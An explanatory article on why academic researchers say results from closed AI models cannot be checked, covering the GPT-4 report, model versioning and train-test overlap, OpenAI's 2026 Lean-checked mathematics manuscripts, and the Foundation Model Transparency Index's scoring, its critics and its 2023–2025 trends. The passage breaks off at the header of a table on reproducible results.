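# Academic AI researchers on lab secrecy, reproducibility and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

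## Why do researchers say that results from closed models cannot be checked?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many applications. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Since 2023, many academic researchers have complained that the companies with the strongest models disclose too little for outsiders to check what they report. A Stanford University team led by Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure this disclosure, and scored companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The companies cite competition and safety as reasons for keeping details private.

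Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the company's own service, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets their programs send questions and receive answers. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Most of the dispute is about reproducibility, the ability of outsiders to obtain a reported result again from what the developer or the researchers have published.

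### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. The report gave scores on many exams and benchmarks, including a simulated bar exam on which the model placed around the top tenth of test takers, but very little information about how OpenAI had built the model. In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for giving "no further details" about the model's architecture and size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI also reported that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but it did not disclose how much compute it had used to train GPT-4.

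Critics responded within a day or two, with differing objections. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, wrote that without the training data, nobody can tell what biases are built into the model, so nobody can make an informed decision about where not to use it. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reported that he also suspected a third motive for keeping the data secret, which was to make it harder for people to sue over the use of their work, as artists had sued Stability AI, whose image generator learned from a public dataset.

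William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that a company has every right to stop competitors from copying its models, but he objected that OpenAI was "masquerading as research". He argued that an academic paper reporting a better score also gives readers a way to validate it, whereas OpenAI had published a long document that looked like such a paper but gave them no way to check its results.

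Vice collected four researchers' reactions to GPT-4. Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, said she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also wanted to know the hours of human labour and the carbon emissions involved in making the model. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence called GPT-4 "a product. Not science". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought "technical report" was a misleading name for a text without technical details, and the linguist Emily Bender accused OpenAI of ignoring the most basic ways to reduce risk. Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported that scientists more widely were excited about the model but frustrated by the secrecy around its engineering.

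Some of these critics had a stake: Falcon's company and Luccioni's both make open-source tools, and Falcon said that many of the people complaining online were OpenAI's competitors. That is a reason to judge their argument on its merits. "Cannot be checked" can mean at least three things, which don't always occur together: outsiders cannot rerun the same test, cannot rebuild the model, or cannot find out why it scored as it did.

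### Running the same test again

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the same questions, the same settings and exactly the same model. Companies change the model behind a given name and eventually retire it, so anyone with an account can send the same questions and mark the answers, but they may not be testing the same model.

An early example came in the month OpenAI released GPT-4, when the company announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex, a model many researchers used, by that Thursday. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported finding 96 papers that mentioned Codex in the abstract, which was probably an undercount. Outsiders would no longer be able to reproduce those papers' results. After protests, OpenAI offered researchers continued access, but they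 had to apply, the company decided whom to admit, and the access would last for an unspecified "limited period". OpenAI did keep dated snapshots of its newer models, but at that time only for three months, which is less time than most journals take to review a paper.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main point was that when a replication on a newer model fails, nobody can tell whether the cause is the change of model or a flaw in the original paper.

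Closed models can change a lot between versions, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call the versioning problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Their leading example is a benchmark that tests whether models can identify prime numbers. When researchers ran it on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores shifted by as much as 60% between versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now offline, so nobody can investigate the difference. Other factors have smaller effects. A chat service may adapt its answers to a user's earlier conversations, and the hardware and software a company uses to run a model also affect its output, though companies rarely if ever disclose them.

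To fix much of this, a provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available long enough for comparisons, and give credible assurances that it was doing both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep a copy of the file.

### Rebuilding the model

Rebuilding a model means training a second one from the published description and checking whether it performs as reported. An outsider needs the architecture, the training data or precise instructions for assembling it, the training method, and enough computing power. OpenAI said it had left nearly all of this information out of the GPT-4 report. Access through a service adds almost nothing, because the service returns answers without describing the model that produced them.

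Falcon complained largely about this loss. Before GPT-4, he said, a skilled team could get close to OpenAI's results because it knew the ingredients. The method that made ChatGPT work well, training a model on people's judgements of its answers, was already a known research technique, and companies such as Anthropic replicated many of the results. He acknowledged that this was never easy, telling VentureBeat that some of the big companies' papers were like a restaurant recipe that four people in the world could cook.

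So only a few groups could ever have checked results by rebuilding the model, and most university groups could not have afforded to rebuild one of GPT-4's size. They still lose something when a lab withholds the recipe, because they could have relied on the groups that did rebuild the model and tested parts of the recipe themselves at a small scale.

Open weights do not solve this problem, because researchers cannot tell from the weights what data or training steps produced them. Only a handful of developers publish more than the weights. The Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM model families also come with their training data, training code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

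### Finding out why a model scored as it did

A score can be repeatable and still mislead. The best-known cause is train-test overlap, where test questions, or close copies of them, were also in the training data.

In an invented example, a company reports that its model scored 72 on a test of 100 questions. The training data included 30 of those questions, and the model answered all 30 correctly. It answered 42 of the other 70 correctly, or 60%. The reported score is true, but 60% is a better estimate of how the model will do on new questions, which is what most readers take a test score to mean. A rival model that scored 65 with none of the test questions in its training data would rank lower in the published results but would probably do better on new questions.

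The arithmetic works for any numbers. If *s* is the score as a fraction, *o* is the share of questions that overlap, and the model answers all the overlapping ones correctly, then its success rate on the rest is

(*s* − *o*) / (1 − *o*),

here (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.60. An outsider sees only *s*. With no overlap the same 72 would mean an ability of 72% on unseen questions, and with half the test in the training data it would mean 44%. (Even the 60% is an estimate. It assumes that the 70 clean questions are about as hard as new ones would be, and with so few of them the sampling error is around six percentage points.) To find *o*, someone has to search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders cannot do that for a closed model, or for an open-weight model whose data is secret. A company could run the search itself and publish the figure, which only some companies do.

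Michaelov and colleagues point out that when a company trains on its users' conversations, a researcher who types test questions into the chat window may be adding those questions to the next model's training data.

Michaelov and colleagues describe two further obstacles to explaining a score. One is that a closed "model" is usually a product built around a model. The product may include hidden instructions that the company puts before every question, filters on the output, web search, a calculator or several models working together. Earlier research had found that giving a system a calculator improves its arithmetic, but a user who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether a good arithmetic score comes from the model or the calculator. They call this the credit assignment problem and see no reliable way around it for current closed products.

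The other obstacle is that most services return little besides text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and many tests depend on those probabilities. For example, a doctor who uses a model for diagnosis may need to know how confident it is in its first suggestion. She can ask it for a percentage, but its answer is not guaranteed to match the probability it computed. Researchers can also use the probabilities to test whether a model's output is consistent with the physical world. If a story has a camper without a pillow stuff an old sweater with something, a researcher could compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves" and to "water". Without those probabilities, she has to ask the model a question instead, which is a different task. Earlier work on grammar judgements suggests that this kind of substitution favours larger and more heavily tuned models,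 many of them closed, so it may overstate the abilities of the models that are hardest to inspect.

### What researchers ask of one another

Academics cannot make companies publish anything, so several of their proposals are rules for their own research. In natural language processing, the field that studies language models, reviewers expect a new method to beat a baseline, an established system used for comparison. Once GPT-4 was the strongest system available, it was the obvious baseline for reviewers to demand. Anna Rogers, a researcher in that field, argued against this demand in April 2023, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. She proposed that a system should count as "a requisite baseline" only if it is "open and reasonably reproducible".

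The rule lets authors compare with GPT-4 but bars reviewers from insisting on it. The post's central claim is much stronger, that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for the purposes of scientific publication. The rule has had some success, as ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for computational linguistics, now advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote in March 2026, they knew of no other policy on studying closed models at any research venue.

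They think researchers should use an open-weight model if they can, and otherwise write down how the closed model threatens their conclusions and what the study does about it. Reviewers, they say, should treat missing precautions as valid grounds for rejection, and editors should consider a mandatory checklist. They answer the objection that only closed models reach the top scores by saying that nobody can properly compare those scores, which makes them a weak reason for choosing a closed model. Their argument is about method and draws on other people's experiments. They show how a finding could go wrong, but not how many published findings have.

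The worry has spread to fields that only use the models. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment by McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, warns that closed models put transparency and reproducibility at risk in psychological research. It recommends that psychologists prioritise open models and standardise what they report. Killian McLoughlin and M. J. Crockett, two of its four authors, also worked on the consensus-based checklist in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling of New York University has a similar concern that a company may change its training data or business model at any time, and that researchers who depend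 on it have no say.

### What access through a service still permits

There is a reasonable reply to all this. Companies now sell access to dated versions, researchers can note the version and the date, and thousands of useful experiments need nothing more. Michaelov and colleagues accept part of it. Their verdicts depend on what a study is for:

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
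|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, outsiders can separate the model from the product around it | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if, in addition, the service returns more than it now does | Yes |
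| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may take training data or code as well |

These researchers also recommend closed models for some work. Anyone who studies how AI affects its users should look at the products that hundreds of millions of people use, and one documented case is enough to show that a product can cause a certain kind of harm.

Dated versions help somewhat with the middle rows. OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o, and naming one in a paper removed a real source of confusion. But the hidden components around the model can still change, and the date is no use once the company has retired that version. Michaelov and colleagues accept that if a company kept its old versions running, outsiders could measure and compare closed systems as complete products, but without being able to say why one did better than another.

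The table seems rather strict on this point. A careful measurement of one version of a model on one date is still evidence about that version, which may be enough for a buyer or a regulator. It is weak evidence for conclusions about language models in general, which many papers want to draw.

### The OpenAI mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Outsiders could not use this closed model even through a service, but they can check much of its output more rigorously than almost any other result in AI.

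Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks a proof step by step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Anyone who has the code can verify the proof without using the model or trusting OpenAI.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these results concerns a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, and its code proves a corollary instead.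 Mathematicians have not yet checked the whole set systematically, though the post's author has no reason to expect failures.

Size can also make checking difficult. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code overwhelmed his computer, and he could compile them only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Papers without Lean code have to be checked by ordinary reading. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts without Lean code within a day of releasing them because of a sign error.

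It is harder to check how the model found the proofs. OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of them, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026). A week earlier, after a survey that drew over 600 replies, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked labs to publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result (*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, 2026). The group also asked labs to state how many problems of comparable difficulty the model had failed to solve, and to search the literature for earlier work containing the same ideas. Like a check for train-test overlap, that search would help show how much of an argument was already in print.

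OpenAI met some of these requests. It gave the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing used, equal to about three hours on its ChatGPT Pro service. But even if all the proofs are correct, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, and that it did so with a single prompt and so little computing.

The mathematicians also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether, because they feared "a two-tier system" in which the labs get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI declined, arguing in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. It said it was working to release the model in question. Mathematicians could then try to reproduce the success rate if they had the full list of problems and the prompts,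 and if OpenAI kept the same version running.

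## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score a company, and what does the score measure?

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Index, with co-authors from Princeton, MIT and, in 2025, Berkeley. To score a company, the team asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what the company has disclosed, and gives one point for every yes. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, took the idea from the social sciences, where composite indexes such as the United Nations' Human Development Index combine many measurements into one number.

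A company earns a point for making a specific statement, whether or not the practice it describes is good. Under the 2023 indicator on wages, a company that disclosed paying its data workers badly would have scored the same as one that disclosed paying them well. The scorers do not audit whether the statements are true.

### From choosing a company to publishing its score

In April 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, aiming for prominent developers and a range of countries, business types and kinds of model. Seven, including the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, agreed to file a company report, which answers the indicators one by one. Of those that declined, one said it was not an AI developer, another that this sort of transparency did not suit a firm selling to businesses, and a third that it was too busy. The team also scored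 six companies that had not filed but were important enough to include: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

The team scores each company on a single flagship model. The team picked that model in 2023, but now companies that file a report choose their own, following guidance to weigh cost, capability and effect on society. AI21 Labs, for example, chose Jamba 1.6, an open-weight model. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues admit in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) that a company could choose its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and that they cannot see enough of a company's operations to tell.

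AI21 Labs then had four weeks to write its report, with up to two more on request. The 2025 indicators fall into three groups:

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, such as the sources and size of the training data, the training compute, the energy used and the cost.
- Model (30) covers the model itself, including its architecture, its test results, its risks and whether anyone can download the weights.
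- Downstream (36) covers distribution and use, for example how many people use the model, what the company forbids them to do and how it handles reports of misuse.

Two team members scored every answer independently. They agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions in 2023, 85.3% of 1,400 in 2024 and 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025. Two people marking at random would also agree quite often, so statisticians correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

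κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. With raw agreement of 85.2%, this kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement: (0.852 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.67. The scorers settled their differences by discussion, but they began with about 15 disagreements per company in the first two editions and 11 in the third, so a gap of two or three points between companies means little.

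Each company then saw its scores, with the reasons, and could contest them. AI21 Labs gained 19 points at this stage, the most of any company, and finished on 66. The average gain in 2025 was 9.7 points. In 2023 it was only 1.25 points among the eight companies that objected, because the team counted nothing published after September 15 of that year. Since 2024, companies have been able to regain lost points by disclosing more. After the company makes a final check, the team publishes the report with the scores.

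### Who collects the information

In 2023 the team searched companies' public documents for answers. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports instead, partly to avoid missing anything and partly to save itself work. These reports could include information that was not yet public. Each report included such information for 16.6 indicators on average, which raised the average score by 14.2 points.

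With this change, the 2024 score measured what a company would say when asked, whereas the 2023 score had measured what a determined reader could find. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues wonder whether information counts as transparent if a systematic search fails to find it.

The 2025 edition mixes the two methods: companies wrote seven of the reports and the team wrote six. Company-written reports scored about twice as high on average. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies can disclose things outsiders couldn't find, such as an organisation chart. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only company-written reports earned a point. But companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, the team compared scores on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights. Companies that wrote their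 own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

That gap looks much smaller than the overall one partly because every company earned two of the six points, for a change log and terms of use. On the other four, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, a ratio of about 1.7. So the companies that did not file probably publish less, but four indicators and 13 companies are too few to tell how much of the overall gap this explains.

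An AI agent helped the team with its reports on six companies by searching the companies' own websites and documents. The agent ran on Claude 4, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies. On average, it found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that the team had found on eight. It did best on downstream indicators, where the information is spread across many pages, and worst on upstream ones, which require close reading of a few long documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people checked everything it found. AI systems did not set or propose any of the published scores.

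### How the questions changed

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025, the team kept nine unchanged, adapted others to make 36 more, and wrote 55 new ones. It made these changes partly because companies had been earning points for useless statements.

The capabilities indicator, for example, became stricter in 2025. Before then, a company earned the point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", and something as broad as "text generation" could count towards it. The company now has to list the capabilities it "specifically optimized for during post-training", which is the further training a model gets after its initial training on broad data. A statement that a model can summarise, translate and write code would have earned the point in 2024 but not in 2025, because readers cannot tell from it whether the company trained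 the model for those tasks or only noticed that it could do them. Seven of the 13 companies met the new standard.

The rule on reproducibility also became stricter. The old indicator covered whether outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluations, but it set no clear standard for deciding. Under the new one, the company must publish its code and the exact prompts it gave the model. Twelve companies published capability results in 2025, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to rerun the tests. No company met a new indicator that requires reporting the measured overlap between training and test data.

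The Index does not measure reproducibility directly. For example, one indicator is whether the company has published a policy on model versions and their retirement. A company could earn that point by announcing that it will retire each version after three months, even though researchers could then no longer repeat their experiments. On a generous count, about a third of the 2025 indicators cover information that would help an outsider rerun a test, rebuild a model or explain its score. Most of the others concern topics such as labour, the environment, safety policies and users.

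Two changes made points easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, rather than all of them. A company that lacks a piece of information can also earn the point by saying so and naming who has it. For example, a start-up that rents its computers can name the cloud provider that knows how much energy they used.

### The critique by open-source researchers

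The most detailed criticism appeared in October 2023, soon after the first edition. Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. Much of their case concerns BLOOMZ, an open-weight model with public training data, built by the BigScience research collaboration. The Index team had scored it as the flagship of Hugging Face, which led the collaboration. The critics state that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the Index, had also contributed to BigScience's earlier model BLOOM, from which BLOOMZ was made.

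The critics mainly object that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had withheld nearly all technical detail, and the critics say it would score 0 under a standard based on research transparency. BLOOMZ lost points on questions about customers it did not have, such as how users can appeal a ban. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a freely downloadable research model.

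The zero is too harsh, since OpenAI did publish test results, but the figures support the general point. Only seven of GPT-4's 48 points came from the upstream group. The 2025 edition partly meets the objection, since all 13 developers are now companies and Wan and colleagues say that the Index measures companies. But the balance of the questions has hardly changed, and at most three of OpenAI's 35 points in 2025 came from upstream. Bommasani and colleagues had defended the downstream questions in advance, arguing that AI affects society most directly through its use. That is a reasonable purpose, but a researcher who wants to know whether results can be checked should therefore look at the upstream score and the reproducibility indicators, not the total.

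The critics also called the Index systematically biased against open models. The 2024 results make this claim less convincing, because StarCoder, an open-weight model from another research collaboration, came first with 85 points on the same 100 questions.

#### Weights and data

The critics calculated that a developer earned only three of 100 points for releasing the weights and the training data, which they consider the two most fundamental steps. In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the Index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer earn six points, including those for a change log and a policy on versions. The critics answered that OpenAI had earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing the model's weights. They also corrected their post, which had at first overlooked the sixth point, for full access to the model.

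This objection still holds in 2025 because every indicator counts equally. Open weights earn one point, the same as giving a third party access to the data. Publishing the data may be worth more than its own point, because it makes many of the other 19 data indicators easier to answer. But a company can earn as many points for policies on acceptable use as another does for releasing its weights, data and training code.

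#### The score for BLOOMZ

The Index gave BLOOMZ 53 points, while critics who scored it themselves gave it 85. The critics say the Index team overlooked information in papers that the model's documentation clearly linked to, such as who owned the computers used for training, and wrongly withheld at least seven points for matters covered by the licence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that documents about BLOOM do not automatically describe BLOOMZ, which took additional data and computing to make, but the critics think this ignores much of what the project had published.

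Company reports largely solve this problem, because developers can now point to the evidence themselves. The risk remains for the six companies that did not file a report in 2025. The AI agent's results show that a careful human search can miss relevant information on a dozen or so indicators, though rarely on upstream ones. Several of the disputed points about BLOOMZ concerned upstream indicators.

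Critics also complained that BLOOMZ lost points because its developer hadn't described how it handled user data, which it never collected. The Index team replied that a developer could earn those points by stating that it does not store or sell such data. The critics thought researchers couldn't reasonably be expected to foresee the question. Developers that file a report now see the questions beforehand.

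#### Box-ticking

Finally, the critics warned that companies would treat the Index as a checklist. They cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and predicted a "pay-to-win game" in which large companies hire people to write documents of little value. For 82 of the indicators, at least one company earned the point in 2023. The Index team took this as evidence that companies could easily disclose more by following their competitors' example. The critics thought it showed companies how to score 82 without changing anything important.

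The Index team had already conceded that companies could game it. The stricter wording of 2025 makes this harder, but that year the team also began giving companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator. Almost every answer from IBM, which scored 95, follows the format of those examples. The answers still contain facts that few competitors publish, including an estimate that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build. The prediction about large companies was partly wrong, since two of the top three in 2025, Writer and AI21 Labs, are start-ups. But the gap between company-written and team-written reports suggests that effort still matters a great deal, so the objection is partly right.

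The critics' smaller objections had mixed success:

| Objection in 2023 | What the team did by 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that rent computers may not know their energy use | Gives the point to a company that says so and names who knows | Met |
| A company with no government inquiries loses a point unless it says so | Dropped the question | Met |
| Two questions on one topic, such as data access, give it extra weight | Combined many of them, but still scores an evaluation and its reproducibility separately | Met in part |
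| Readers cannot see how much contesting changed the scores | Reports the average and the largest change, but not every company's | Met in part |
| No reliable detector of AI-written text exists, so companies may exaggerate | Kept a question about detection | Stands |
| Scores should reflect disagreement between scorers | Reports the agreement rate, but puts no error bars on the scores | Stands |

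The worry about detectors may be exaggerated. OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn its text detector because the tool was inaccurate, and its score rose by one point.

Apart from the quoted correspondence, the team has responded to the critique mainly by changing its methods. Wan and colleagues do not cite the post, but they thank Lambert, its first author, for reviewing the 2025 indicators.

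### The authors' interests

All three papers list the authors' ties to companies. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI in 2022 and was a consultant to Microsoft until May 2023. The Index does not cover Together AI, but the company sells services for running open-weight models, so it could benefit from a ranking in which open developers tend to do well. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020. Longpre worked at Google in 2022 and again as an intern in 2024, and in 2023 he took part in projects connected with BigCode, the collaboration behind StarCoder.

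Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the third edition came out. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised all scores by the time he took the job, that he did no further work on the project and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. The Stanford centre and its parent institute also have partnerships with Google and IBM, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the results. The team publishes the company reports and the scores for each indicator, so readers can check the scoring by marking the same answers again.

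## Have the companies become less transparent since 2023?

The average score on the Index was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. These averages are weak evidence of either a rise or a fall in transparency, because the list of companies, the questions and the way of collecting answers all changed over that period. The fall is smaller when the same companies are compared over time. Meta and OpenAI probably disclose less than they did, while IBM and Writer disclose more.

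| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Weights of the model scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Open |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Open |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Closed |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Closed |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Open |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Open |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Open |
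| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Closed |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Closed |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Closed |
| Average of the whole edition | 37 | 58 | 41 | |

The first two averages include companies that are no longer in the Index. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28 in one passage, but the exact average they report, 40.69, matches only the scores in the table.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the average Foundation Model Transparency Index score as 40 under the heading "AI companies grew less transparent this year". This is the December 2025 average with the decimals cut off. A journal published the paper on the December 2025 edition in 2026, but a newer edition of the index does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

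### Why scores rose in 2024

Most of the rise came from asking companies for information they had not yet published. Bommasani and colleagues attribute 14.2 points of the 2024 average to this information. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only seven points above the first edition's.

Some of the new information was substantial. The average score for compute rose from 17% of the available points to 51%, and six companies gave new information about how much compute they had used. Writer, for example, reported training its model for 74 days on 1,024 chips, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

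The score for data labour, the work of people who write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers said they used no outside workers. The other 11 scored 36%. The score for access to the training data itself fell from 20% to 7%.

AI21 Labs gained 50 points, the most of any company, and about half of its 2024 score came from new information. AI21 advertised the result as a sign that its models were reliable, but the Index does not measure reliability.

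Even in the year Index scores rose, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency in the industry had been declining for several years. The Index cannot measure that earlier decline because it has no scores from before its first edition, which came out seven months after the GPT-4 report. By then, OpenAI had already stopped describing how it built its models.

### Testing the fall of 17 points

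The team scored only nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, and their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2. The fall in the overall average, 17.2 points before rounding, therefore has three parts:

- 2.6 points came from the departure of five developers, which had averaged 62.6 in 2024.
- 6.1 points came from lower scores among the nine companies that stayed.
- 8.5 points came from the arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

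Nearly two thirds of the fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers make the 2025 edition more representative of the industry, but their low scores are not evidence that any company has become less transparent. The Index team also wrote the reports for all four, and reports written by the team tend to score lower.

Other groupings give quite different trends. Apart from the first row, these averages are not the Index team's own but simple arithmetic on its published scores:

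| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Seven of those nine that filed their own reports both times | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Six scored in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 |

The third row is the most careful comparison, because it holds constant both the companies and who wrote the reports. It shows the average score falling by less than two points. Five of the seven companies scored lower, but large gains by IBM (31 points) and Writer (16) almost offset their losses.

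The last row covers the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, except Microsoft. As a group they score about the same as in 2023, but the range of their scores has narrowed, from 12 to 54 in 2023 to 31 to 46 in 2025. Amazon gained 27 points over the two years, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one.

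Even these comparisons cannot separate changes in companies' behaviour from changes in the indicators. In 2024, six indicators covered a model's basic properties, and companies earned 89% of those points on average. The 2025 edition has a single indicator for basic properties, and a company earns it only by disclosing the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, so a company that withholds only the size earns no point. Similarly, the average score for capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, although 12 of the 13 companies still published test results. Other changes made points easier to earn, so the net effect on the scores is unknown.

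A different sign of decline does not involve scoring at all. Bommasani and colleagues report that 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to file reports in 2024, and only 30% in 2025. The drop is partly a result of whom they asked, because the second list was longer and included more companies that had never taken part. But Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI had all filed in 2024 and did not do so when the team asked again. (Anthropic did discuss its scores with the team at length.)

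### What companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of decline is that companies disclosed facts about one model and then withheld them for its successor. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It gave none of these figures for Jamba 1.6, the model it chose for the index in 2025.

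OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of the computers for GPT-4, but a year later it named no provider for o3. It also wrote much less about how it enforces its usage policy. For GPT-4, it had described a mix of human reviewers and automated systems, with penalties ranging from warnings to bans.

In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan model and give them time to switch. In 2025, it said it does not publish its versioning rules for its Nova models, although its cloud service labels each model with its life-cycle stage. Five other companies, including Mistral and xAI, also publish no versioning rules.

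Meta's case is the most serious. It published a technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4, its flagship in 2025. Among other things, it no longer disclosed the stages and objectives of training or the instructions it gave the people who produced training data. Its score fell in all three groups of indicators, by 8 points upstream, 13 on the model and 8 downstream. Google published a report on Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

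Some of the examples that Wan and colleagues give are less convincing than others. They count it as a step back that Meta disclosed the number of chips for Llama 2 but only their type for Llama 4. Yet Meta also disclosed the total time for Llama 4, 7.38 million chip-hours, which is more useful for estimating training compute than the number of chips alone.

Mistral's 37-point drop is also hard to interpret. In 2024 the company chose to be scored on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, but in 2025 the team scored it on Medium 3, a closed one. Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 to zero. The drop may reflect the change of product more than a new attitude to disclosure, since a company can sell closed models and still release open ones.

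All of these are examples of decline, so they cannot show how common it is. IBM, by contrast, raised its upstream score by 12 points to the maximum and earned points on six indicators where no other company did. Writer also improved, mainly on downstream questions.

### What outsiders could check in 2025

For reproducibility, the level of disclosure matters more than the trend, and it is low. The counts below are out of 13 companies:

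| Kind of result | Published it | Published enough to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
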